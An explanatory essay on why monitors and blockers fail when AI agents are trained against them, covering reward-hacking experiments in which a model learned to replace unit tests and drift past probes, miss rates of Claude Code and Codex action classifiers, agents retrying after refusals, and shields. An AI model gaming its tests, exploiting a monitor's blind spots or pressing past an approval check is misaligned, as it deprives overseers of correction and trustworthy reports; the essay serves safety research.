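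| Honest, succeeds 35% of the time | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| Honest, succeeds 49% of the time | 1.67 | 1.07 |
| Exploit | 0.80 | 1.40 |

The model solved about 20% of the coding problems before training. At that rate, cheating and honesty yield the same average reward under the 90% monitor, but on a problem the model never solves, cheating yields much more. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so the model still has an incentive to cheat on the hardest problems even if the average over all problems favours honesty. Under the 70% monitor, cheating yields more reward than honesty in every row of the table. That monitor therefore compares well with the real monitors partly because the real ones did badly.

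Easier problems made the exploit less common, as premise 2 would suggest, because honest attempts succeed more often on them. When the researchers replaced the standard problems with ones the model could already solve 49% of the time, only 60% of unmonitored runs learned the exploit, and it took hold about 70 steps later on average. Doubling training to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the exploit.

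### What a test score leaves out

Higher accuracy meant fewer exploits among the random monitors, but among the real ones, accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how training turned out. Two of the judges, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, were both right about 85% of the time on the test data and caught about 67% of exploits. Yet models trained under GLM 5.1, the more capable judge, solved 19.4% of new problems, compared with 12.7% under Qwen3 235B. The more capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting a judge reason before it answered helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

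The judges shared some weaknesses. In three runs where the Qwen judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same model's answers. Using one of these judges as a hidden second classifier would therefore have added only limited protection, although Wong and colleagues note that stronger judges or better instructions might have reduced the effect.

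The probe failed in two stages. First, the model produced more of the exploits that the probe had misjudged from the start. Later, once exploits were already common, the model's internal activity changed in a way that lowered the probe's scores, creating new systematic misses. A blocker that takes the screen as input is less exposed to this second problem, because an agent can change the screen only by acting, whereas a probe's input comes from the network that training is altering.

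The researchers trained a new probe on answers from three unmonitored runs that had learned the exploit, and it did much better than the ordinary probe. When they repeated those three runs with the new probe as a penalty, no exploit emerged and the probe's scores did not drift. It also suppressed the exploit in seven runs with the data in new orders, but there its scores drifted about as much as the ordinary probe's, so the monitor was becoming less reliable even though the model still behaved well.

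### Strong penalties, weak penalties and screening

Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the threshold for flagging and whether the penalty grew with the monitor's score. To compare the settings, they measured the ratio of the average penalty to the rest of the reward in the first 20 steps. Runs with a higher ratio learned the exploit less often (correlation −0.65). With probes, those runs also showed more drift, but the correlation was weaker (magnitude 0.24).

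Light or infrequent penalties did not stop the exploit at all. Cheating was still worthwhile despite the occasional penalty, so the model did not need to evade the monitor. When the researchers doubled the penalty and made it grow with the probe's score, the model ended up giving useless answers that avoided the penalty in 40% of runs.

In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never adopted the exploit, and the share of answers the probe flagged fell from about 60% to almost zero. All of those flags had been false alarms, so the drift made the probe more accurate on the answers the model was giving. But when the researchers tested the probe on known exploits, the share it caught had fallen from 89% to 48%. A monitor that issues no vetoes may therefore have weakened, even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

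Screening gives the model less to learn from, because flagged answers are not penalized. Screening with probes prevented drift completely, but some runs still learned exploits that the probe had missed from the start. Screening with judges had no benefit.

Screening also failed in four of ten runs when the labels were perfect. The researchers had defined an exploit as an answer that replaced the tests and did not solve the problem. The screen removed every such answer, but it kept answers that replaced the tests and also solved the problem, as well as failed attempts to cheat. Training on these answers reinforced the habit of trying to cheat, and full exploits became common too. The definition was too narrow to prevent this, and without a penalty, nothing in training discouraged the exploits themselves.

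The equivalent for a blocker would be an overseer who vetoes only the last step towards a catastrophe. The agent could keep learning the earlier steps, and the blocker would have to stop the last one every time. Penalizing the agent for the last step would discourage the earlier ones too.

### Why an earlier experiment seemed to disagree

The team's preliminary experiments of December 2025 appear to show the opposite. A probe used as a penalty prevented the exploit in all three runs, although it was only about 80% accurate during training. A random monitor with 90% accuracy failed in one of three runs.

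The main difference was the probe's training data. The December probe was trained on answers that used the same loophole or close variants of it, while November's ordinary coding probe was trained on deception in unrelated tasks. When the researchers trained a November probe on examples of the exploit, it suppressed the exploit again. Both sets of results therefore indicate that a probe works far better when it has been trained on the behaviour it is meant to catch.

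Both results also fit the idea that accuracy doesn't show which kinds of errors a monitor makes. A real monitor can do better than a random one of the same accuracy if its errors are mostly harmless, such as wrongly flagging answers that are close to cheating. The researchers suggested that the December probe might have been detecting early signs of the exploit. One December judge was right only about half the time during training but caught 85% to 95% of exploits, and using it as a penalty still gave some protection.

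The December runs were also shorter, at 200 steps, and there were only three for each design. Screening with perfect labels looked safe in those runs. But if the true failure rate were 40%, as in November, when four out of ten runs failed, three runs in a row would still succeed about 22% of the time. A few clean training runs with any blocker are likewise weak evidence that the next one will be clean. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an intermediate paper with two of the three tasks, also describes variability between runs as a central difficulty.

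### Better designs

Wong and colleagues used what they had learned from the coding task to improve the monitors for the other two tasks. They lowered the threshold so that the monitor flagged more answers and replaced some of the hardest problems with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge or, when the monitor was a probe, screening instead of a penalty.

In the medical task, the ordinary probe had no effect. The improved version cut the rate of exploits by 22.4 percentage points compared with no monitor and lowered performance by 1.2 points. The improved judge cut the rate by 23.2 points with no loss of performance. Both brought the rate down to that of a model trained without the loophole.

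The new threshold for the medical probe would be hard to use in a blocker. On test data, it raised the share of exploits caught from 18% to 75%, but it also raised false alarms from 10% to 48%. Screening out a good answer during training wastes one example, but a blocker that vetoed nearly half of an agent's safe actions would probably stop it from doing its job.

The biography results were more uneven. The ordinary judge did not reduce exploits, while the improved judge cut them by 86.2 percentage points. Under the improved judge, 32% of the model's factual claims were correct, compared with 11% without a monitor and 49% when the reward had no loophole. The improved probe cut exploits by only 9 points. It caught 68% of the cases in its own training data but only about 30% of the exploits that emerged as the model trained. The same weakness makes the handover from a human to a blocker unreliable.

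An earlier abstract by Wong and colleagues reported that better designs had reduced exploits from 70–100% to zero. The November paper reports only that some designs returned exploits to pre-training levels, and it concludes that no method removed them entirely without affecting performance. The evidence is also limited to one small model, Qwen3-4B, which did not reason before answering, and to loopholes the researchers already knew about. A larger model might get past a monitor that Qwen3-4B could not, and a developer who does not know about a loophole cannot collect examples of it to train a probe.

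### Classifiers that approve a deployed agent's actions

The classifier that checks Claude Code's commands stops an action before it runs, so in that respect it is closer to a blocker than the monitors in the training experiments are. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists it as part of the agent's built-in starting mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for OpenAI's agent Codex.

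However, neither company reports training the agent against the classifier. An agent that encounters a classifier only in deployment receives no reward for getting past it, and its policy does not change when it succeeds. The published error rates therefore show how well these classifiers work before any agent is trained against them, much like the judges' test scores before the coding runs.

| Classifier | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
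|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real cases where the agent exceeded its instructions | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out | 5.7% |
| Codex | Artificial cases where the agent exceeded its instructions | 9.7% |
| Codex | Artificial cases where hidden text in a file or web page misled the agent | 0.7% |

The tests differ too much to rank the two products, but they show that a classifier's miss rate depends heavily on the kind of danger. The one test based on real cases gave the worst result.

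In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A request to tidy up some work, for example, does not permit the agent to erase the work's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. These misses are systematic in the sense of premise 1, even though nobody has trained an agent to look for them. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) lists three sources of such errors: the classifier's judgement, too little information about what an action will affect, and unclear rules about what the user has authorised.

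An agent can still put some pressure on a classifier within a single session by trying again after a refusal. Trębacz and colleagues write that training an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval check as "just another obstacle to overcome". Codex receives a reason with each refusal, which in more than half of cases helps it find an acceptable alternative. These reasons could also help an agent find a version of the forbidden action that passes. OpenAI watches for attempts to game the reviewer and stops the agent after repeated refusals. Claude Code hands control to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

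These limits on the number of attempts matter because each further attempt gives the agent another chance to succeed. If every attempt at a dangerous action had a separate 17% chance of passing, an agent that made up to three attempts would succeed about 43% of the time, and one with unlimited attempts would be almost certain to succeed. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that refuses an action will probably refuse a near copy of it. But even twenty attempts is far fewer than the 100,000 answers in one of the coding runs.

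The separation between use and training would end if a developer trained a future agent on sessions run under the classifier and rewarded that agent for finishing the task. The pay-off condition would then apply to the classifier as it does to a blocker.

These systems also face a different kind of pressure from outside attackers. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products with hidden instructions designed to mislead the agent. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of the attacks succeeded without a classifier and 5.8% succeeded with Auto-review. No attack succeeded against Claude models with Anthropic's classifier, but only 0.09% had succeeded without it, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

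In a separate exercise, the safety company Apollo Research tested Claude Code's classifier on artificial dangerous actions and gave Anthropic some of the actions it missed. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the files and systems it was protecting. Apollo then retested it, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement carried over to new attacks, but the attacks came from a fixed test set, and no agent was learning from the classifier's remaining misses while Anthropic was improving it.

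## Retraining the blocker or computing it from a model

An agent in training, unlike the attacks in Apollo's fixed test set, keeps changing while engineers look for the blocker's mistakes. To make premise 5 false, they have to correct those mistakes before the agent learns to exploit them. They can retrain the blocker as the agent changes, which requires new labels from a person. Or they can replace it with a shield, which a program computes from a model of the environment and a written safety rule rather than from a record of vetoes that can go out of date.

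### Which side adapts faster

Models of strategic classification usually assume that a designer announces a rule and everyone else responds immediately. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when both sides adapt gradually. It models this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. Its main result is that whichever side updates more slowly becomes the leader.

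If a company replaces its spam filter every few months and spammers change their messages every week, the spammers have plenty of time to find whatever passes the current filter. The filter is the leader and the spammers are followers. If the company instead retrains the filter every few hours, the filter soon adapts to any new kind of message. A spammer's earnings that week then depend on how the filter will respond, so the spammer becomes the leader.

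To put this more exactly, let L(μ, θ) be the designer's loss when the classifier is θ and the agents behave in the way μ. A designer who updates slowly, and keeps adjusting, approaches the classifier that minimises

L(μ*(θ), θ)

where μ*(θ) is the agents' best response to θ. If the designer updates quickly, the agents approach the behaviour that is best for them once the classifier has responded to it.

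Leading is often not an advantage. In one example, the designer predicts an outcome by linear regression, and people can shift their features by up to a distance B to raise their predicted score. If the features' true effect has size 1 and B is 2, the designer's loss beyond unavoidable noise is 0.4 when the designer leads and 0.25 when the people lead. The people also do better when they lead, raising their average score by 0.5 instead of 0.4. When B is 1 or less, the order makes no difference.

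A frozen blocker is the extreme case of a slow classifier, and it does worse than the slow designer in the theorem. That designer tries a rule, waits for the response, measures the loss and adjusts the rule. A frozen blocker is trained only once, on early vetoes, as if nobody would respond to it, and the agent then has unlimited time to adapt.

Adjusting slowly also means accepting losses for many rounds. In the theorem, the designer's average excess loss over T rounds shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. Each round must also be long enough for the agents to find the current rule's weaknesses. A lender can absorb the bad loans made in the meantime, but a blocker's designer would have to accept catastrophes.

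A neural agent breaks most of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that the designer's loss, after the agents respond, is convex (bowl-shaped), so that going downhill leads to the lowest point, but with neural networks on both sides there are usually many separate low points. It assumes that each side has only one best response, although many policies can earn the same reward. It also assumes that the agents' average result approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, which deep reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee. The Road Runner agent settled on dying repeatedly in Level 1, which Saunders and colleagues call a local optimum that a human player would never be stuck in.

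The half of the theorem about fast designers also requires losses that change smoothly, but a blocker's verdict flips at its threshold. Zrnic and colleagues relax the convexity requirement in some cases and prove convergence to a local optimum. The theorem can therefore be used to predict the direction of the effect, but not its size for a particular agent. A frozen blocker does fully meet the condition that the designer and the agent adapt at very different speeds.

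Fast retraining has its own weakness, because it lets the agent influence the next version of the blocker. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-sharing drivers who log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to respond to the shortage, and log back on at the higher fare. An agent could learn such a trick only if its training credited early actions with rewards earned under a later blocker, and ordinary training rarely counts rewards that far ahead. But an agent can distort the data used for retraining without planning to, as the Space Invaders agent did by staying near one barrier.

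Unlike the operator of a spam filter, engineers control the speed of both the agent and the blocker, so they can pause the agent, review its recent behaviour, retrain the blocker and then continue. How often they can do this depends on how much human time each review takes.

### What new vetoes cost

Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula for the time a person must spend overseeing an agent:

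C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time needed to label one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples needed to train the blocker. In Pong, labelling took 0.8 seconds, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 examples were enough:

0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

The ratio was this low because the new agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to stay out, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already that careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

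0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days

of continuous watching. That is more than 330 working days of eight hours, to teach a network that a paddle should not go too low. Faster labelling helps only so much. Saunders and colleagues put the limit of human speed at about 0.1 seconds per observation, which would still mean two weeks without a break.

The better an agent behaves, the fewer examples it supplies for training the blocker. Saunders and colleagues point out that agents that learn faster can increase the human labor required, because they stop attempting catastrophes sooner. The problem is worst for retraining, which happens after the handover, when the agent has already learned to avoid most vetoes.

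Some dangers appear only late in training. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player can die by walking off a ledge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms that have ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing the agent for that long would take at least a year. At 0.8 seconds per frame, the speed of oversight in Pong, it would take two and a half years.

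Checking for a new exploit takes less time than collecting a full training set. If the agent exploits a miss once in every 10,000 frames, independently each time, a reviewer has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 30,000 frames, which take under seven hours to watch. For a miss exploited once in 100,000 frames, the same chance requires 67 hours of review. Engineers can't safely lengthen the time between reviews by limiting the policy's KL divergence alone, because rare behaviour can change greatly within such a limit.

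Collecting labels becomes quick again once the agent regularly uses an exploit. At its worst, the Road Runner agent died about once in 200 frames, so a person could have collected 120 examples in a little over five hours, and could have vetoed each death while doing so. The formula therefore implies that correction is practical mostly after the agent has learned the exploit, which is too late for a designer who wanted no catastrophes at all.

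### How robotics repaired its success classifiers

Robotics researchers have dealt for years with robots that learn to fool the image classifier that supplies their reward. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, robots trained with a fixed classifier failed every trial of three tasks.

One repair is VICE, which *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes. The method adds every state the robot visits to the classifier's training data, labels it a failure, and updates the classifier after each round. If the robot finds an image that fools the classifier, that image soon appears many times in the training data as a failure, and its score falls. Real successes are also labeled failures, but their scores stay high because they resemble the success images a person supplied at the start.

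The other repair is to ask a person. The robot in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* showed a user one image at fixed intervals and asked whether the task was complete. Choosing the image with the highest success score since the last question gave better results than choosing images on which the classifier was least certain, because only an image that scores as a success can be a false success. Choosing by uncertainty is standard practice, but it didn't work well in this case.

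They tested both repairs on a real robot arm, starting with 80 images of success for each task. The table shows how often the trained robot succeeded in ten trials.

| Task | Questions asked | Fixed classifier | VICE | Questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

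Ten trials per task is a small test, but the results are consistent with how each repair works. VICE removes false successes automatically, but it can also lower the score of real successes when it starts with few examples. The questions supply more confirmed successes, and in the book task a person labelled only 75 of about 19,000 time steps.

A fixed classifier can also work if people prepare it well. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) trained robots on four assembly tasks with classifiers frozen before reinforcement learning began. For each task, they collected about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 of failure, deliberately including near misses such as a partly inserted memory module. A person also took control whenever the robot behaved unsafely or badly. The final policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials. Johannsmeier and Narang do not say whether a person or the classifier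 judged those trials. If the classifier did, the success rates could include trials in which the robot fooled it.

### Why VICE does not carry over to a blocker

VICE depends on an automatic label that is nearly always right. Early in training the robot almost never succeeds, so the software can label everything as a failure. Retraining a blocker the same way would mean labeling everything the agent does as catastrophic. With the careful Pong agent, that label would be wrong 99,999 times in 100,000, and the retrained blocker would soon block every action.

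If every action that the blocker allows were labeled safe, 99,999 out of 100,000 labels would be correct. But the one wrong label would be on a catastrophe that the blocker had missed, so retraining on these labels would make the blocker more confident in its mistake.

A designer could copy VICE more closely by storing actions that a person had approved and treating everything else as dangerous. The approved actions would keep their scores, as the success images do in VICE. But the blocker would allow only behaviour that resembled the approved actions, so the agent could not do the task in new ways, even better ones.

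Asking a person carries over better to blockers, but the robot's rule for choosing what to ask about doesn't. A high success score is rare enough to be suspicious, while nearly every action gets a low danger score, so low scores can't be used to pick which actions to review. Because training reinforces missed catastrophes that earn reward, a reviewer could start with allowed actions that have recently become more common and earned more reward. This would probably have caught the Road Runner exploit early.

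The remaining difference is that a question about a catastrophic action has to come before the action, whereas the robot could ask about an image after the event, since a false success harms nobody.

### Asking before the action

Saunders and colleagues suggested that the human could rest while the agent stayed in familiar, safe regions, then return when it approached something new. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the software would call the human when the agent was about to enter a new room. If the task can wait, the software could instead delay an unfamiliar action until someone had time to judge it. They did not test either idea.

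They also stated a strict condition that, for every new catastrophe, the software must either block the action or make sure that a human is watching. Whatever decides when to call the human must therefore have no misses. If a trained network makes that decision, it can fail in the same way and on the same inputs as the blocker, when a dangerous scene looks familiar.

Theory gives some support to asking for help. The guarantee by Plaut and colleagues covers only avoiding catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends it to agents that must also earn reward in environments where some mistakes are permanent. Under the extended guarantee, an agent that consults a mentor can be both safe and effective in the long run.

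The proof relies on a measure of how similar two states are, and its error bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If an agent needs an example within a tenth of the range on every dimension, about 100 examples cover two dimensions, but covering ten takes ten billion. Some earlier guarantees don't need a similarity measure, but their bounds grow with the number of states, and a 42-by-42-pixel image with only two shades has 2^1764 possible states. These are worst-case bounds, and real images have far more structure than the proofs assume. Still, nobody has proved a useful guarantee for an agent that sees the world through a camera.

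Engineers can deliberately seek out rare catastrophes instead of waiting for them. Saunders and colleagues proposed agents that explore aggressively at first, or that practise finding catastrophes in a simulator. If such an agent attempted a catastrophe in every tenth observation, the labour formula would give 16 minutes for the 120 Pong examples instead of 110 days. Johannsmeier and Narang did a version of this by hand when they staged near misses, as did Apollo when it attacked Claude Code's classifier.

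An agent rewarded for any catastrophe will mostly find the obvious ones, which the blocker probably stops already. Rewarding it only for catastrophes that get past the current blocker would make it search for the blocker's mistakes. This search would still miss catastrophes that only a more capable agent could cause, and in the real world a person would have to stop every attempt the blocker let through.

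### How a shield works

A shield avoids the need for vetoes. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes software that computes a shield after the user supplies a model of the environment, a safety rule such as "never enter the lava", and the highest risk they will accept, δ.

For every state in the model, the program works out the lowest possible probability of eventually breaking the rule, assuming that the agent acts as safely as it can from then on. The risk of taking action a in state s is the average of these probabilities over the states that might follow:

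risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × p(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving to s′, and p(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of disaster from there. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most δ.

Suppose an agent is crossing slippery ground beside lava, and each step has a 10% chance of sliding it one square towards the lava. On the square next to the lava, each step has a 10% risk of sliding the agent in. One square further away, the agent would have to slide twice, so the risk is about 1% if it heads for safety after the first slide. A shield with δ = 0.01 keeps the agent about two squares from the lava, and one with δ = 0.001 keeps it about three squares away.

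A shield can hide the forbidden actions from the agent, or it can let the agent choose and replace any unsafe choice. If every action's risk exceeds δ, the shield allows the least risky one, as the Road Runner blocker did. When other actors share the environment, the program can assume that they will do whatever is most dangerous, which gives a worst-case guarantee.

Pranger and Könighofer tested their shields in small grid worlds, with five training runs for each setting. On slippery ground beside lava, shielded agents broke the rule only a few times and earned high reward early. Unshielded agents reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. In another grid, with a patrolling opponent and a shield that allowed no risk, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal while avoiding the opponent, which the unshielded agent never learned to do.

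The limit δ applies to each decision and assumes that the agent will act safely afterwards, so an agent that keeps taking small permitted risks can exceed δ in total. If each of 100 decisions carried a 1% risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%. Setting δ to zero removes this problem but may leave the agent unable to act where every action carries some risk.

If δ is zero and the model is correct, a shield has no misses for the agent to find, however hard it searches, so premise 1 is false. This guarantee depends entirely on what the user supplied.

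### What the guarantee depends on

Pranger and Könighofer call building the model a "formidable challenge" outside the grid worlds for which their software generates models automatically. Their method also lists every state explicitly, so it works only for small environments. A 20-by-20 grid has 400 positions, so an agent and one opponent can be arranged in 160,000 ways, and an agent and four opponents in about ten trillion. Users can shrink the model by leaving out everything that doesn't affect safety, but they have to identify those things correctly.

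The shield must also identify which state of the model the agent is in. In a grid world, the software can read the coordinates directly. A car's shield would have to locate pedestrians from camera images, probably with a trained network. Even if it perfectly enforced "never drive into a person", it would not brake for someone whose reflective strips hid them from the detector. The learned error would then be in the perception system instead of the blocker, and an agent could find it in the same way.

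A mathematical proof about learning under a rule doesn't show that the rule is right. In Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *GUARDIAN*, a hand-written rule states which actions are permitted, and the software replaces any other action with the nearest permitted one. The agent learns values that satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max over permitted a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

This differs from ordinary Q-learning, where the maximum includes actions a supervisor would stop. Cai and colleagues prove that each update reduces any error to at most γ times its previous size, so the values converge to those of the best policy the rule permits. Restricted agents can also perform well. On 26 Atari games, the method's normalised mean score was 3.02, 45% above earlier methods that combine recorded and new experience.

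The proof holds for any rule, including a wrong one. If the rule permits a catastrophe that yields more reward than every safe option, the values converge to those of a policy that causes it. The same would happen if someone used a learned blocker as the rule. Ordinary Q-learning can be slowed by proposing actions that the blocker stops, but this version considers only the actions that the rule permits.

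### Shields with learned models

When nobody can write the model down, engineers can learn it from data. The shield then predicts what each action will lead to, and its errors come from wrong predictions.

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with simulated diabetes patients. They used eight safety-focused algorithms to train policies that recommend insulin and meals. Each policy learned from a single patient and then treated nine others for a simulated week. For seven of the eight algorithms, the share of time patients' blood glucose stayed in the healthy range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. The eighth did badly on all the patients. Training on one patient makes this a severe test, but it shows that a safety limit learned in one setting may offer little protection in another.

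The researchers then added a shield that used a learned model to forecast each patient's glucose and discouraged actions that seemed likely to push it out of range. In patients with type 2 diabetes who used an insulin pump, the shield raised time in range by about 14 points for two of the algorithms. It helped very little for some other algorithms and patient groups.

The comparison shield followed fixed rules without forecasts, and it often made patients worse. When glucose was high, the rules required a large dose of insulin, which drove glucose too low. The rules then required food, which drove it up again. Nobody had trained this shield on vetoes, so it had no learned errors, but its designers had not foreseen how the rules would interact.

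The forecasting shield's theorem assumes that the model overestimates glucose by no more than ε with probability at least 1 − α. Under that assumption, if the shield stops actions whose forecast falls below the danger level plus ε, an action it permits will keep glucose above the danger level with probability at least 1 − α. The danger level was 70 mg/dL and the shield's threshold was 80, a margin of 10.

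In practice the shield gave less protection than the theorem suggests. It made risky actions less likely but did not rule them out. The researchers also switched off the forecasts whenever glucose was between 60 and 80, because small errors there made the shield overreact. The theorem therefore does not cover decisions made just above or below the danger level.

A larger gap opens if an agent searches over actions, because the theorem's assumption concerns any single action, while an optimiser tends to select actions that the model wrongly predicts are safe. The researchers added the shield after the diabetes policies had finished training, so the policies could not learn to exploit it.

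*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) trained agents under a learned shield. The agents were simulated robots that moved around obstacles, and friction, gravity, mass and other properties changed between episodes. The shield estimated the current physics from recent movements and widened its safety margin when its predictions had been poor. These properties ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 on the study's scale during training. The tests used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added extra obstacles.

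The shield worked best when combined with a training method that steered the policy away from danger. This combination balanced reward and safety better than the six comparison algorithms, even under the unfamiliar physics. The robots came close enough to danger to trigger the shield's full check in about 7% to 29% of cases, depending on the task.

The underlying prediction network stayed fixed for two million training steps, and the agents did not visibly learn to defeat it, which is evidence against the worry about frozen classifiers. But these agents also lost reward for actual collisions, so they were usually worse off when the shield missed one. With an Atari-style blocker, once the human leaves, the agent is penalized only for actions the blocker vetoes, so it receives no penalty for a catastrophe the blocker misses.

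The theorem in this study bounds the long-run rate of violations by

δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

where δ is the chance that a prediction falls outside its margin and ε̄ reflects how often the shield fails to find a safe action. The researchers set δ to 2%. Even if ε̄ were zero, the bound would allow 20 violations in 1,000 steps, and Kwon and colleagues say that guaranteeing ε̄ = 0 would require complete knowledge of the physics. They name "false confidence" as the main risk of their method.

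### Catastrophes that nobody can write down

Supporters of shields can fairly say that a computed shield doesn't copy mistakes from past vetoes, depend on early data that may become unrepresentative, or add blind spots to those in its model. Its assumptions are also written down, so an engineer can check them one at a time, which nobody can do with a network's weights.

The objection to computing a blocker from a model is that people use learned blockers mainly where they can't write the rule. Saunders and colleagues argued that a hand-coded program for recognising danger would not scale to complex settings. One of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted thousands of offensive messages before the company took it down. A list of forbidden words can't define an offensive message, and a model of the environment would have to include how readers react.

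The Atari games show where each approach fits. The learned blocker succeeded most clearly in Pong, where it wasn't needed because a programmer could have written the rule in one line. In Road Runner the rule is just as short, "do not lose a life on Level 1", but enforcing it in advance requires a model of how the coyote moves. For the chatbot Tay, there is no such rule to enforce.

When designers can't define a catastrophe precisely, they can sometimes write a broader rule that covers it and is easy to state. Nobody can define every harmful leak of private data, but a rule that a program may not connect to the internet prevents leaks over the network without defining them. Limiting a delivery robot to walking pace doesn't require a model of which collisions would be serious. Such rules also block useful actions. A programming agent without internet access can't download the libraries it needs,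 and once its owners allow those downloads, something has to judge which connections are safe.
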